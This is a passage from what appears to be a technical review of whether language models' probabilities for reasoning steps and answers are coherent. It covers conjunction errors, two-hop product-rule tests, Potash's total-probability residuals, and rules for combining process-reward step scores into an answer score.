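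More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that coherence could help people choose between models before anyone knows the answers. But the comparison covers 15 models, ten of them from just two companies, and better models may be both more coherent and more accurate. Some of the models also had training data from after the forecast dates, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

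Joint events raised incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added the 16 combinations of their ranges, a bettor's guaranteed profit rose by 0.24 cents per dollar, more than GPT-OSS-120B's average for one stock. Part of such an increase could be automatic, since extra events give the bettor more options and can never lower the profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events each. In one kind of set, four joint events covered every way one stock could fall in a certain range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the other kind, the joint events belonged to different ranges and had no such total to match. The guaranteed profit was higher for the first kind, by 0.10 cents per dollar for two stocks and by 0.21 cents in a similar comparison for two days.

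This matters for step-by-step reasoning because "every step is correct" is a joint event. An error of a fraction of a cent is small, but it came from GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the 15 models, on questions that included all the relevant numbers in a standard format.

Irrelevant remarks also increased the model's incoherence, by up to about tenfold. The effect was largest when the requester said they felt optimistic about the stock or that their gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. Even a mention of coffee that morning had a measurable effect. The 70% figure may have pulled the model's estimates toward it, as anchors do with people. If it raised the probability of an event from 0.4 to 0.5 and that of its complement from 0.6 to 0.63, for example, the two would add up to 1.13 instead of 1. Some of these remarks might reasonably change a forecast, but the probabilities should still be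 coherent.

Incoherence fell when the question included a count of past returns in each range, but rose when the question named the company or quoted a headline about it. Incoherence also rose sharply when the model was told to start from the past frequencies and then apply its own judgement, perhaps because the model made a different adjustment for each event.

Asking about all 14 events in one question was by far the most effective change and made GPT-OSS-120B almost perfectly coherent. Asking about an event and its complement together helped less, and pairing events that were neither complements nor parts of each other made it less coherent. Jhang found a similar effect for conjunctions in newer models. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the probabilities of a conjunction, its parts and the disjunction in one reply, the conjunction's probability fell by 2 to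 3 points relative to that of its less likely part.

A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them. It may therefore appear coherent when it lists the probabilities of its steps and its answer in a single reply, but give conflicting numbers when prompted for each one separately.

### Unpacking and rival answers

There may not yet be a direct test of support theory in language models. One could test it by repeating the experiment on causes of death, asking each question in a separate session.

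*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks 19 models what percentages they attach to words such as "likely" and "unlikely". It describes a failure of the two percentages to add up to 100 as a form of subadditivity, but acknowledges that this differs from unpacking an event. If "likely" means 70% to someone and "unlikely" means 20%, they use the words unevenly, but their probabilities for any particular event can still be coherent.

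Andrews and Sarkar's forecasts contain many wholes and parts, since each combination of ranges is a whole that other questions split up. Their measure gives the size of the incoherence but not its direction. In the one case they print, the whole has a higher probability than its parts combined, which is the reverse of what support theory predicts. They chose this case because it was particularly incoherent, so it may not be typical. Zhu and Griffiths found the pattern seen in people in the older models they tested, with the parts exceeding the whole on average. Jev's total of 1.14 for three outcomes is in the same direction. These results don't show that a vague description hid some of the possibilities, because a general bias towards yes would also inflate the probability of each part.

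Sampling agreement can't give subadditive confidences for rival answers to one question, because it divides a fixed number of samples among the answers and the shares always add up to 1. Stated confidences can be subadditive if the model rates each answer in a separate session, and some methods are based on the assumption that they will be. Jhang describes one such method, DiNCo, which collects separate confidences for incompatible claims and then rescales them to make them consistent with each other.

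The answers also have to exclude each other. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache. If 6 of 20 samples are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, the agreement on acetaminophen is only 0.3, although both answers are right. Coherent probabilities that each answer is right could add up to nearly 2.

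Wang and colleagues measured the effect with 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. For the 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48% with one correct answer to 62% with six, while agreement among its sampled answers fell from 51% to 36%. Its stated confidence stayed above 92% throughout. On a mix of all these questions, adding up the confidence of several likely answers gave better results than using the top answer's confidence alone. That sum measures the chance that the model can give at least one correct answer, not the probability that any particular answer is correct.

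### Does noise explain the errors?

Costello and Watts's model of random misreading predicts that if an event splits into n exclusive parts, the judgements of the parts will total (n − 1) × d more than the judgement of the whole on average, where d is the chance of misreading a remembered case. With d = 0.05, the answers to separate questions about ten possible places for the first mistake in a solution would total 0.45 more than the direct probability of a mistake. When the parts cover every possibility, their judgements should total 1 + (n − 2) × d on average. Costello and Watts use this to explain why people's answers for two complements add up to about 1, while their answers for longer lists of exclusive possibilities add up to more.

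Jev's total of 1.14 for three outcomes fits the formula if d is 0.14. But the formula can't explain Cho and Koshiyama's results, because it makes the probabilities of complements add up to 100% on average, whatever the value of d. It could explain them if the two kinds of misreading had different rates. A model that misread "no" cases as "yes" 10 percentage points more often than it misread "yes" cases as "no" would give complements an average total of 110%, as GPT-5.4 did. The errors would then include a bias towards yes, so they would no longer be pure noise.

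Repeating questions gives further evidence that noise does not cause most of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability all five times for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, and averaging the five answers reduced its incoherence only modestly. Averaging should have removed much more if noise were the main cause. Imannezhad and colleagues also found that models of judgement that include noise fitted GPT-5's answers poorly, and that an early quantum model without noise fitted them better. The quantum model allows a conjunction to be judged more probable than one of its parts but never more probable than both, which matches GPT-5's errors.

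A model that gives identical answers to a repeated question may still be noisy. Its error could vary unpredictably from one wording to another but stay the same each time it sees a given wording, so repeating the question would never reveal it. The effect of mentioning coffee suggests that some errors are of this kind, since the remark changed only the text. If so, someone who doubts a model's probability for a step will learn more by rewording the question several ways than by repeating it.

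## Tests that compare a model's answer with its own decomposition

One question in MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each combine several facts, asks for the harbour around the place where *Australian Ninja Warrior* was filmed. A model can answer directly, or it can first name the place (Cockatoo Island) and then the harbour (Sydney Harbour). If the model's probabilities are coherent, the probability it gives the answer directly matches the probability calculated from the two steps.

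These tests use parts that a model would have to work out to reach the answer, unlike questions about Linda or the weather. They therefore provide the most direct evidence available on whether step-level and answer-level probabilities are coherent.

### The product rule on two-hop questions

Matta and colleagues sampled 1,500 MuSiQue questions that take two facts to answer, and calculated this gap for each one:

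gap = | c(whole question) − c(correct first answer) × c(second question, given the correct first answer) |

For the whole question and the second question, c is the highest confidence in any answer among 16 samples. Suppose 12 of 16 samples answer the whole question with Sydney Harbour, 10 of 16 name Cockatoo Island as the location, and 14 of 16 answer Sydney Harbour once the question mentions the island. If we measure confidence by sampling agreement, the gap is 0.75 − 0.625 × 0.875 ≈ 0.20.

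For the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, the average gap was 0.257 with sampling agreement, 0.268 with token-based confidence and 0.060 with stated confidence. Stated confidence appears more coherent only because nearly all of its values were close to 1.

A model that assigns 1 to everything passes this test perfectly, because 1 × 1 = 1. A model that assigns 0.95 to everything has a gap of 0.95 − 0.95² = 0.05, close to the one observed, even if its confidence doesn't depend on the question. Token-based confidences were also extreme, but some were near 0 and others near 1. If the model assigns nearly 1 to the whole and nearly 0 to a part, the gap is almost 1, and a minority of such cases would be enough to produce an average of 0.268.

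A model's confidences in different answers to the same question can add up to far more than 1, a problem that multiplying confidences hides. Matta and colleagues added up a model's confidence in all the different answers it gave to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The total should be 1, but with stated confidence it was off by 5.055 on average, about as much as if the model had given six different answers and put each at nearly 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a milder version for multiple-choice questions, where average confidence in the four options added up to more than 100% under every method tested.

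Such saturation is common. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that six of seven small models stated 95% confidence or more on over 87% of trials. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and three numbers made up more than 78% of each model's replies. Their confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. But a model that never states less than 85% can't be coherent about long solutions. If it gives each of ten steps 95%, for example, its confidence in the answer should be about 60%.

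### How a coherent model can fail the test

The gap of 0.257 for sampling agreement looks like real incoherence, because sampling agreement isn't saturated. But the formula could also produce a gap. It counts only the route through the correct first answer, and each side uses the highest confidence in any final answer, so the two sides may be measuring confidence in different answers.

Suppose a model is unsure who wrote a novel. It gives 0.6 to author A, who did write it, and 0.4 to author B. It thinks A was probably born in Canada (0.6) but possibly in Ireland (0.4), and it is certain that B was born in Ireland. Its probabilities for the author's birthplace are then:

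| | Ireland | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| A wrote the novel | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| B wrote the novel | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.36 |

These probabilities are coherent. The model's best answer to the whole question is Ireland, at 0.64. If the question names A as the author, the best answer becomes Canada, at 0.6. The formula multiplies the 0.6 for Canada by the 0.6 for A and compares the result, 0.36, with the 0.64 for Ireland. The gap is 0.28, slightly more than the average that Matta and colleagues found.

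They also tested whether confidence rises when a question gets easier. They reasoned that a question supplying the correct first answer is easier than the whole question, so a coherent model should be at least as confident in answering it. When confidence was measured by sampling agreement, Qwen was less confident in the easier question in 31.0% of cases. With stated confidence, this happened in only 4.9% of cases, because stated values near 1 leave little room for a difference.

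The coherent model in the example also fails this test, because its confidence falls from 0.64 to 0.60. Both questions have the same correct answer, but the model has to allow for the possibility that B wrote the novel, and learning that A wrote it removes the model's best reason for expecting Ireland.

Chance also produces failures, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. Suppose that over many samples a model would give its most common answer 70% of the time for the whole question and 80% for the easier one. In a test with 16 samples of each, the whole question would still show higher agreement about 19% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations aren't sampling noise, because one of them, sensitivity to paraphrasing, grew when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16. That increase doesn't rule out noise as a cause of the failures on two-hop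 questions.

Qwen may still be incoherent, but 0.257 and 31% don't measure how incoherent it is. Both tests are fairer for questions where nearly every sample gives the correct first answer, because other routes then hardly matter. Results for those questions alone would be more informative.

Matta and colleagues also tested the effects of prompting and training on models from 2024. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its average gap from 0.244 to 0.144. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on human preferences had a 15% larger gap than the original. The standard errors they report imply only about 35 to 40 usable questions per model, so each average gap has a standard error of about 0.04. The benefit of step-by-step prompting is therefore plausible but uncertain, and the larger gap after preference training could easily be due to chance.

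### Adding up every route

The problem with the single route disappears if the composed probability sums over every possible first answer, weighting each by its probability, as the law of total probability requires. For the novel, this gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64 for Ireland, the same as the direct probability.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, built a test on this rule. Each item contains records from which a model must infer something they don't state. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and a table shows how often each was right in the past. The correct probabilities follow from the numbers in the item:

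- The plant will close, P(X): 0.307
- The Vigoum Gazette, which reports that it won't close, is a careful source, P(z): 0.258
- The plant will close if the Gazette is careful, P(X | z): 0.114
- The plant will close if the Gazette is careless: 0.374

These fit together, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for every probability in a separate session. The residual is the difference between the direct and composed probabilities in log-odds:

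residual = ln(direct / (1 − direct)) − ln(composed / (1 − composed))

On this scale, doubling a probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from a third to a half. When the probabilities are close to 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of roughly 2.5 percentage points. The residual is positive when the direct probability is higher.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives their average absolute residuals and the same gaps in percentage points. The other columns split the incoherence by source and give the average length of the models' reasoning.

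| Model | Mean residual | Percentage points | Wording noise | Persistent incoherence | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
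| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The averages come from only 90 items, and the estimates of noise and persistent incoherence from only 57. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly more coherent than the bottom three models, but most adjacent models in the table scored too close together to rank with confidence.

### Wording noise and persistent incoherence

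A model can have a large residual because its answers change with the wording of the question, or because its judgements conflict under any wording. To tell these apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If an item's residuals are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average zero and count as noise. If all three are +0.3, the incoherence is persistent. An average of three noisy residuals still contains some noise, so Potash subtracts it:

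persistent incoherence² = mean of (an item's average residual)² − (variance between wordings) / 3

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both have a mean residual of 0.26 and similar wording noise. But GLM's persistent incoherence is 0.11, with a 95% interval that includes zero, while Gemini's is 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging the answers to several wordings would probably remove most of GLM's incoherence but not the persistent part of Gemini's. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't remove that part either, because it varies in size and direction from item to item.

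DeepSeek V4-Pro's residuals were close to zero on most items (the median was 0.013) but large on a few. Its persistent incoherence is higher than its mean residual because the formula squares the residuals, which gives large ones more weight.

Potash's three wordings differ only in their opening words, so "persistent" may be too strong a word for the residuals that stayed the same across them. In the stock forecasts described earlier, a passing mention of coffee affected a model's coherence. Changing the name of a newspaper or the order of the records might likewise change some of these residuals.

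### Calculations and conjunctive claims

Residuals were close to zero on invented items that gave all the numbers needed for the calculation, such as the textile plant item. No model's average residual on these items exceeded 0.055. The models could evidently apply the law of total probability when they could work everything out exactly.

Some models had large residuals even when they were given all the numbers. Potash also used claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, and replaced the real names with invented ones. One claim is that a company headquartered in a certain building publishes a certain author, whose books cover subjects such as the Cold War. The claim is true only if all its parts are true. With all the numbers given, average residuals on such claims ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.38 for Claude Haiku 5.5. When the records used words such as "almost always" instead of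 numbers, the averages were 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku.

Of all Potash's items, these claims are the most like a chain of reasoning. The whole claim can be true only if the company publishes the author, so the simple product is correct here, unlike in the novel example. The probability that the company publishes the author is 0.487, and the probability of the whole claim given that fact is 0.939, so the probability of the whole claim is 0.487 × 0.939, or about 0.46.

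The models erred in opposite directions on these claims. Haiku's direct probabilities were higher than its composed ones, by 0.22 on average when it had all the numbers. DeepSeek's were 0.19 higher when the evidence was verbal. Both differences would be expected if the models overrated conjunctions, as people tend to. But with verbal evidence, Gemini's direct probabilities were 0.32 lower than its composed ones, so no single bias explains all the models' errors.

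### Coherence, error and longer reasoning

Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. A user can calculate the residual without knowing the truth, so it could help identify unreliable answers. Part of the correlation is automatic, because if two estimates are 1 apart in log-odds, at least one must be 0.5 or more from the truth.

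The residual doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Potash looked at cases where the direct and composed probabilities differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds. The composed probability was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's 25 cases, but in only 28% of Haiku's 32. Across all cases, it was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so replacing direct answers with composed ones wouldn't reliably improve accuracy.

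A model sometimes answers every sub-question correctly but gets the overall answer wrong. In one test, DeepSeek was given records for 300 batteries and asked what share would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from an older production line, which lasted longer when charged this way than newer ones did. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the share among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. In separate sessions, it gave the correct share of batteries from each line and the correct success rate for each, which together imply the correct answer, 60.5%.

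Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Comparing models could mislead because they differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Models were neither more nor less coherent on wordings that led to longer reasoning, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. This controls for difficulty, but the lengths varied by chance, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that set the length deliberately.

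### Categories and labels

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, applied the same arithmetic to classifying 2,500 short texts. The study tested Jev and Laya, an open model that also returns probabilities instead of text. Joy asked the models for the probability of each specific label directly, then of each broad category, and then of each label within its category. A label's composed probability is its category's probability times its probability within that category.

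The probability of a category should equal the sum of the direct probabilities of its labels. Depending on the dataset, making the two agree would require moving 22% to 35% of Jev's probability from one category to another, and 42% to 69% of Laya's. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, Jev chose the right label 91.0% of the time but the right category only 68.3%, even though the label determines the category.

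Some of this conflict may come from different interpretations of the categories. Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1 when classifying a request for help with paying an electricity bill. When it had to choose a broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" a probability of 0. The dataset puts bill payments under "banking", so the composed probability of "pay bill" was 0. Jev may have understood the request but interpreted "utility" differently from the dataset's creators.

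The order of the options also affects a model's direct probabilities. On CLINC150, reordering the options moved 6% of Jev's direct probability from one label to another, too little to explain most of its incoherence. For Laya it moved 55%, so much of Laya's apparent incoherence may be sensitivity to order.

As in Potash's tests, neither estimate was better for every model. Using composed probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy on CLINC150 by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

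### Comparing answers instead of probabilities

Comparing a model's answers is simpler and requires no probabilities. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, did this with GPT-3 and GPT-4, using nested arithmetic such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). They asked for the value of 2 × 3, put the model's answer into the original expression, and checked whether the new total matched the model's direct answer.

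Every model was consistent less than half the time in arithmetic and less than 65% of the time when translating geography questions into a database language. In 90% of the inconsistent arithmetic cases, the model had calculated the part correctly but gave two different totals. These older models answered without writing out their working, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current reasoning models.

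The test also mixes consistency with correctness. Suppose a model answers 7 for 2 × 3, and 10 for both 7 + (6 / 2) and the original expression. These answers agree with each other, but Chen and colleagues count them as inconsistent because the answer to 2 × 3 is wrong. Their finding that more accurate models were also more consistent therefore follows partly from their definition of consistency.

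Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, removed this requirement. They asked a model the whole question, then asked it for the first fact, put its answer into the second question whether or not it was right, and compared the two final answers. The word "operadic" comes from operads, a branch of mathematics about building things by repeated substitution.

The study tested 12 models that don't reason at length before answering, on four collections of 403 to 625 questions. Models whose two answers agreed more often were more accurate, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.94. A new model's agreement rate predicted its accuracy to within 3.0 percentage points on average, without an answer key for that model. Sampling agreement worked about as well on two of the collections but much worse on the other two, perhaps because repeated mistakes also raise it.

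The check also helped identify which individual answers were right. Bottman and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one. Adding their check to agreement among three samples raised this rate by 9 to 16 percentage points. For five reasoning models, they took the two parts from the model's own chain of thought, and the gain was 5 to 13 points. With ten samples instead of three, that gain fell to between 1 and 5 points, and the interval included zero for two of the four collections. In the reasoning models, agreement among three samples predicted correctness better than the check did when each was used alone.

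The correlation with accuracy depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. On DROP, a set of questions about passages, mostly with numerical answers, it was 0.86 when "two months" counted as matching "2", but 0.37 under the dataset's own stricter rule.

Comparing a model's direct answer with the one it reaches in parts doesn't prove whether the direct answer is right. Llama 3.3 70B gave "coastal mountains" both ways as the rainiest place in the state where a certain school is, but the expected answer was the Coast Range. The same model correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked directly which mythology the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides belongs to. When it took the question in parts, it first named the city of Sicyon. The second question was only what Sicyon is "a part of", without the word "mythology", so the model named the surrounding region.

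Even a coherent model can give one answer directly and another by working through the parts. In the novel example, the most likely author is A, and A's most likely birthplace is Canada, so working through the parts gives Canada. The direct answer is Ireland, which is more probable overall because either author could have been born there. Taking the most likely answer at each step ignores the possibility that the other author wrote the novel and was born in Ireland.

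### What explains the different results

The five tests differ mainly in how they combine the parts and which first answers they take into account.

| Test | What it combines | First answers or categories it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matta and colleagues | Two confidences, multiplied | The correct one only | Average gap of 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Potash | Stated probabilities, weighted and added | All | Average gap of 0.015 to 0.061 |
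| Joy | Category and label probabilities, multiplied | All | 22% to 69% of probability would have to move for categories and labels to agree |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers | The model's own, if correct | Less than half consistent in arithmetic |
| Bottman and colleagues | Answers | The model's own, right or wrong | Agreement correlates with accuracy at 0.86 to 0.94 |

The gaps in Potash's test are much smaller than the 0.257 that Matta and colleagues found with sampling agreement. The two studies used different models, questions, kinds of confidence and formulas, so this difference does not show that newer models have become coherent. Comparisons within each study are more informative because they hold most of these factors fixed.

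The way of eliciting confidence can change the result about fourfold, since Qwen's figures of 0.257 and 0.060 come from the same questions. Potash's results also rely on stated probabilities but mostly avoid saturation. The correct answers lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model couldn't do well by always answering near 1. The questions were also about events such as a plant closing, not about whether the model's own answer was right.

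The average residual depends most on the task. Claude Haiku 5.5's was 0.002 when it diagnosed machine faults from complete numbers and 0.80 on conjunctive claims with verbal evidence. Models differ mainly on the harder tasks. All seven were nearly perfect on the fault diagnoses, but their average residuals on the conjunctive claims ranged from 0.16 to 0.80. Some of that range may reflect settings, since Grok ran with low reasoning effort and GLM and DeepSeek with high.

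The results on reasoning may also be compatible, because some reasoning may improve coherence even if more reasoning doesn't. Llama 3 8B became more coherent when its prompt asked for written steps, while Potash compared models that were already reasoning.

None of the five tests compares a model's confidence in its answer with the probabilities it states for the steps in its own solution. Bottman and colleagues took steps from models' own reasoning but compared only answers. Potash compared probabilities, but for steps that the test supplied. One could combine the two methods by collecting the different first answers in a model's own samples, then asking the model in separate sessions for the probability of each first answer, the probability of the final answer given each one, and the probability of the final answer on its own. For the novel, this would take five probabilities: one for Ireland,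 one for each author, and one for Ireland given each author. The coherent model would then have a residual of zero.

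## Combining step scores into a score for the answer

Asking a model for several probabilities about every question would be slow, so most working systems get one score for each step and combine the scores into a single number for the answer. The scores often come from a process reward model, but a system can also use the model's own confidence. The right way to combine the scores depends on what they mean, and developers use "step score" for several different probabilities.

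### What a step score can mean

A local score is the marginal probability that a step follows from the text before it, even if that text contains a mistake. A conditional score is the probability that a step is correct, given that all earlier steps were correct. A success score is the probability that the solution so far will end in the right answer. A correct but unnecessary multiplication can have a high local score and a low success score.

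The labels used in training largely determine which of these a process reward model learns. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the main sources of these labels. The annotators of PRM800K stopped labelling a solution after its first mistake. A model that learns from their labels is therefore trained only on steps whose predecessors were all correct, so its output is closest to a conditional score. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 dataset, was labelled without annotators. A model continued each partial solution several times, and the labels are based on whether the continuations reached the right answer, which makes them closer to success scores.

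Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, explicitly define their step score as a success score. Their training data contain 16 continuations of each partial solution, so if 11 are right, the usual label is 11/16, or 0.69. Such labels are rough, with a standard error of about 0.11 if the true chance of success is 0.7. Li and colleagues therefore train their model to predict both the score and how reliable it is.

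### One trace with three sets of scores

Suppose a school has 16 classes of 25 pupils. Enrollment rises by 10%, 40 pupils leave, enrollment rises by 10% again, and each remaining pupil pays $3 for a trip. A model calculates the total paid in five steps, and a scorer assesses the steps without an answer key. The scorer assumes that if the model can add 10% once, it can do it again, and that a solution with a wrong step never reaches the right answer.

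| Step | Local score | Conditional score | Success score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 16 classes of 25 make 400 pupils | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2. A rise of 10% makes 440 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3. 40 leave, so 400 remain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 4. Another rise of 10% makes 440 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5. At $3 each, they pay $1,320 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The conditional scores multiply to 0.95 × 0.90 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.81. By the chain rule, this is the probability that all five steps are correct, no matter how the errors are related.

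The local scores multiply to only 0.73. Multiplying local scores gives the right result if errors are independent, but steps 2 and 4 depend on the same understanding of percentages, so the product counts one possible misunderstanding twice.

The success scores multiply to 0.21, but this product counts much the same risk five times because each score already includes the risk of mistakes in all five steps. The last success score, 0.81, is already the probability that the answer is correct, so it can be used on its own. It is higher than the 0.70 after step 1 because the later steps, once written, seemed less likely to contain mistakes than the scorer had predicted.

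### Product, minimum, mean and last score

Systems also use other rules to combine the scores. The table applies four common ones to the same trace, where the coherent probability for the answer is 0.81.

| Rule | Local scores | Conditional scores | Success scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

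The product of the conditional step scores equals the probability that the answer is correct only if a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer. If a solution can still reach the correct answer after a wrong step, the product is too low.

Taking the minimum gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. With local or conditional scores, the minimum can't be lower than the probability that every step is correct, but in a long solution it can be far higher. For local scores, the minimum equals that probability if all the other steps are certain to be correct whenever the lowest-scoring step is correct.

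The mean of the local scores is the probability that a randomly chosen step is correct, not the probability that all the steps are correct. If one step is certainly wrong and the other four are certainly right, the mean is 0.8, although the solution has failed. Padding also raises the mean. In the example, adding five sentences that restate the question, each with a score of 1, would raise it from 0.94 to 0.97.

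Using the last step's score as the answer's score suits success scores. With local scores, this method ignores everything before the last step, so a solution that misreads the problem at the start can still get 0.95 because its last step correctly multiplies the wrong total by 3.

People often combine step scores with rules that don't match what the scores mean. Li and colleagues report that the standard selector averages success scores, even though the last score alone should be the probability that the answer is correct. Averaging may still pick better solutions, because each score is a noisy estimate and the mean of five scores varies less than any single score.

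How accurate an answer's score needs to be depends on how it is used. A system that picks the best of several solutions uses only their ranking. Squaring every score would turn 0.81 into 0.66 but leave the ranking unchanged, so a rule for combining step scores can produce a good ranking and still give poor probabilities. A system that sends any answer scoring below 0.9 to a person needs calibrated scores. For the answer's score to agree with the step scores, the rule has to follow from what the step scores mean.

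### Comparisons of the rules

Most experiments test only whether the scores rank successes above failures. They usually measure this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) tested whether scoring each step detects errors better than scoring the whole response at once. A small Llama model from 2024 solved GSM8K problems with a calculator and answered linked questions about a passage from CoQA, a collection of conversations. The table gives the AUC for five of the scorers they tested.

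| Scorer | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to predict errors | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A token-based measure | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Scoring by step was better for every scorer on CoQA, but results were mixed on GSM8K. The abstract reports a gain of up to 15%, which doesn't match the detailed results, where the relative change ranges from −40% to +62%.

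The difference between the datasets makes sense because a single overall judgement has to cover a lot of text in CoQA. A conversation has 13.5 questions on average, and one wrong answer makes the whole response wrong. The Llama model got 81.2% of individual answers right but only 16.1% of whole conversations. If errors were independent, it would get a conversation of average length entirely right only about 6% of the time. So the errors probably cluster, although variation in conversation length would also raise the share of conversations that are entirely right.

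Mavi and colleagues describe a rule that flags a response if any step is too likely to be wrong. This rule needs the maximum of the steps' error probabilities, which comes from the step with the lowest probability of being correct. Their formula instead takes the minimum error probability, which would come from the safest step.

They also found that 60 of 879 GSM8K solutions reached the right answer through a flawed step. In one, the model invented the ages of two people, but the question depended only on their sum, which was right. For this model, the probability that every step is correct would therefore be about 7 percentage points lower than the probability that the answer is correct. The trained scorer caught 60% of these cases when it judged each step and 37% when it judged the whole response.

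The choice of rule seems to matter less when scores are used to weight votes. In *CER*, Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had older small models answer each question ten times and state an intermediate answer at the end of every step. They multiplied the token probabilities within each intermediate answer, such as 440, then took a weighted mean across steps, with the fifth step counting five times as much as the first. They used this mean to weight each solution's vote for its final answer.

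On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4% with equal votes and 58.2% with the weighted mean. It scored 57.6% with the minimum, 56.4% with the harmonic mean, and 59.4% with a mean whose weights doubled at each step. With 500 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so these figures don't show which rule is best. Razghandi and colleagues report that multiplying the step scores also gave comparable results. The clearest exception in their results is OLMo 2, which scored 40.0% on the same problems with the harmonic mean and between 46.0% and 48.2% with the other rules.

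Most rules did about equally well because the final answer was chosen by a vote that adds up the confidences of the solutions behind each answer. If six solutions agree on one answer with an average confidence of 0.7, and four agree on another with 0.9, the totals are 4.2 and 3.6, so the majority answer wins. A different rule for combining steps would usually have to change the confidences a lot to reverse that result. Using only the last answer's confidence gave lower accuracy, though, so the earlier steps did carry useful information.

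### When the rule matters more than the confidence

Agents give the opposite result. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had agents state a confidence with every action and tested how well these confidences predicted whether the task would succeed. One prompt discarded earlier confidences, and another kept them in the agent's history. The table gives the AUC for GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

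| Rule | Confidences discarded | Confidences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Changing the rule for combining step scores changed the AUC by up to 0.26, while changing the prompt changed it by at most 0.11. No rule was best everywhere. On tasks using copies of real websites, the last confidence from the first prompt had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, and the minimum had the highest AUC, 0.56. Each figure comes from about 100 tasks, so small differences mean little, but choosing a different rule could easily reverse a comparison between two ways of eliciting confidence.

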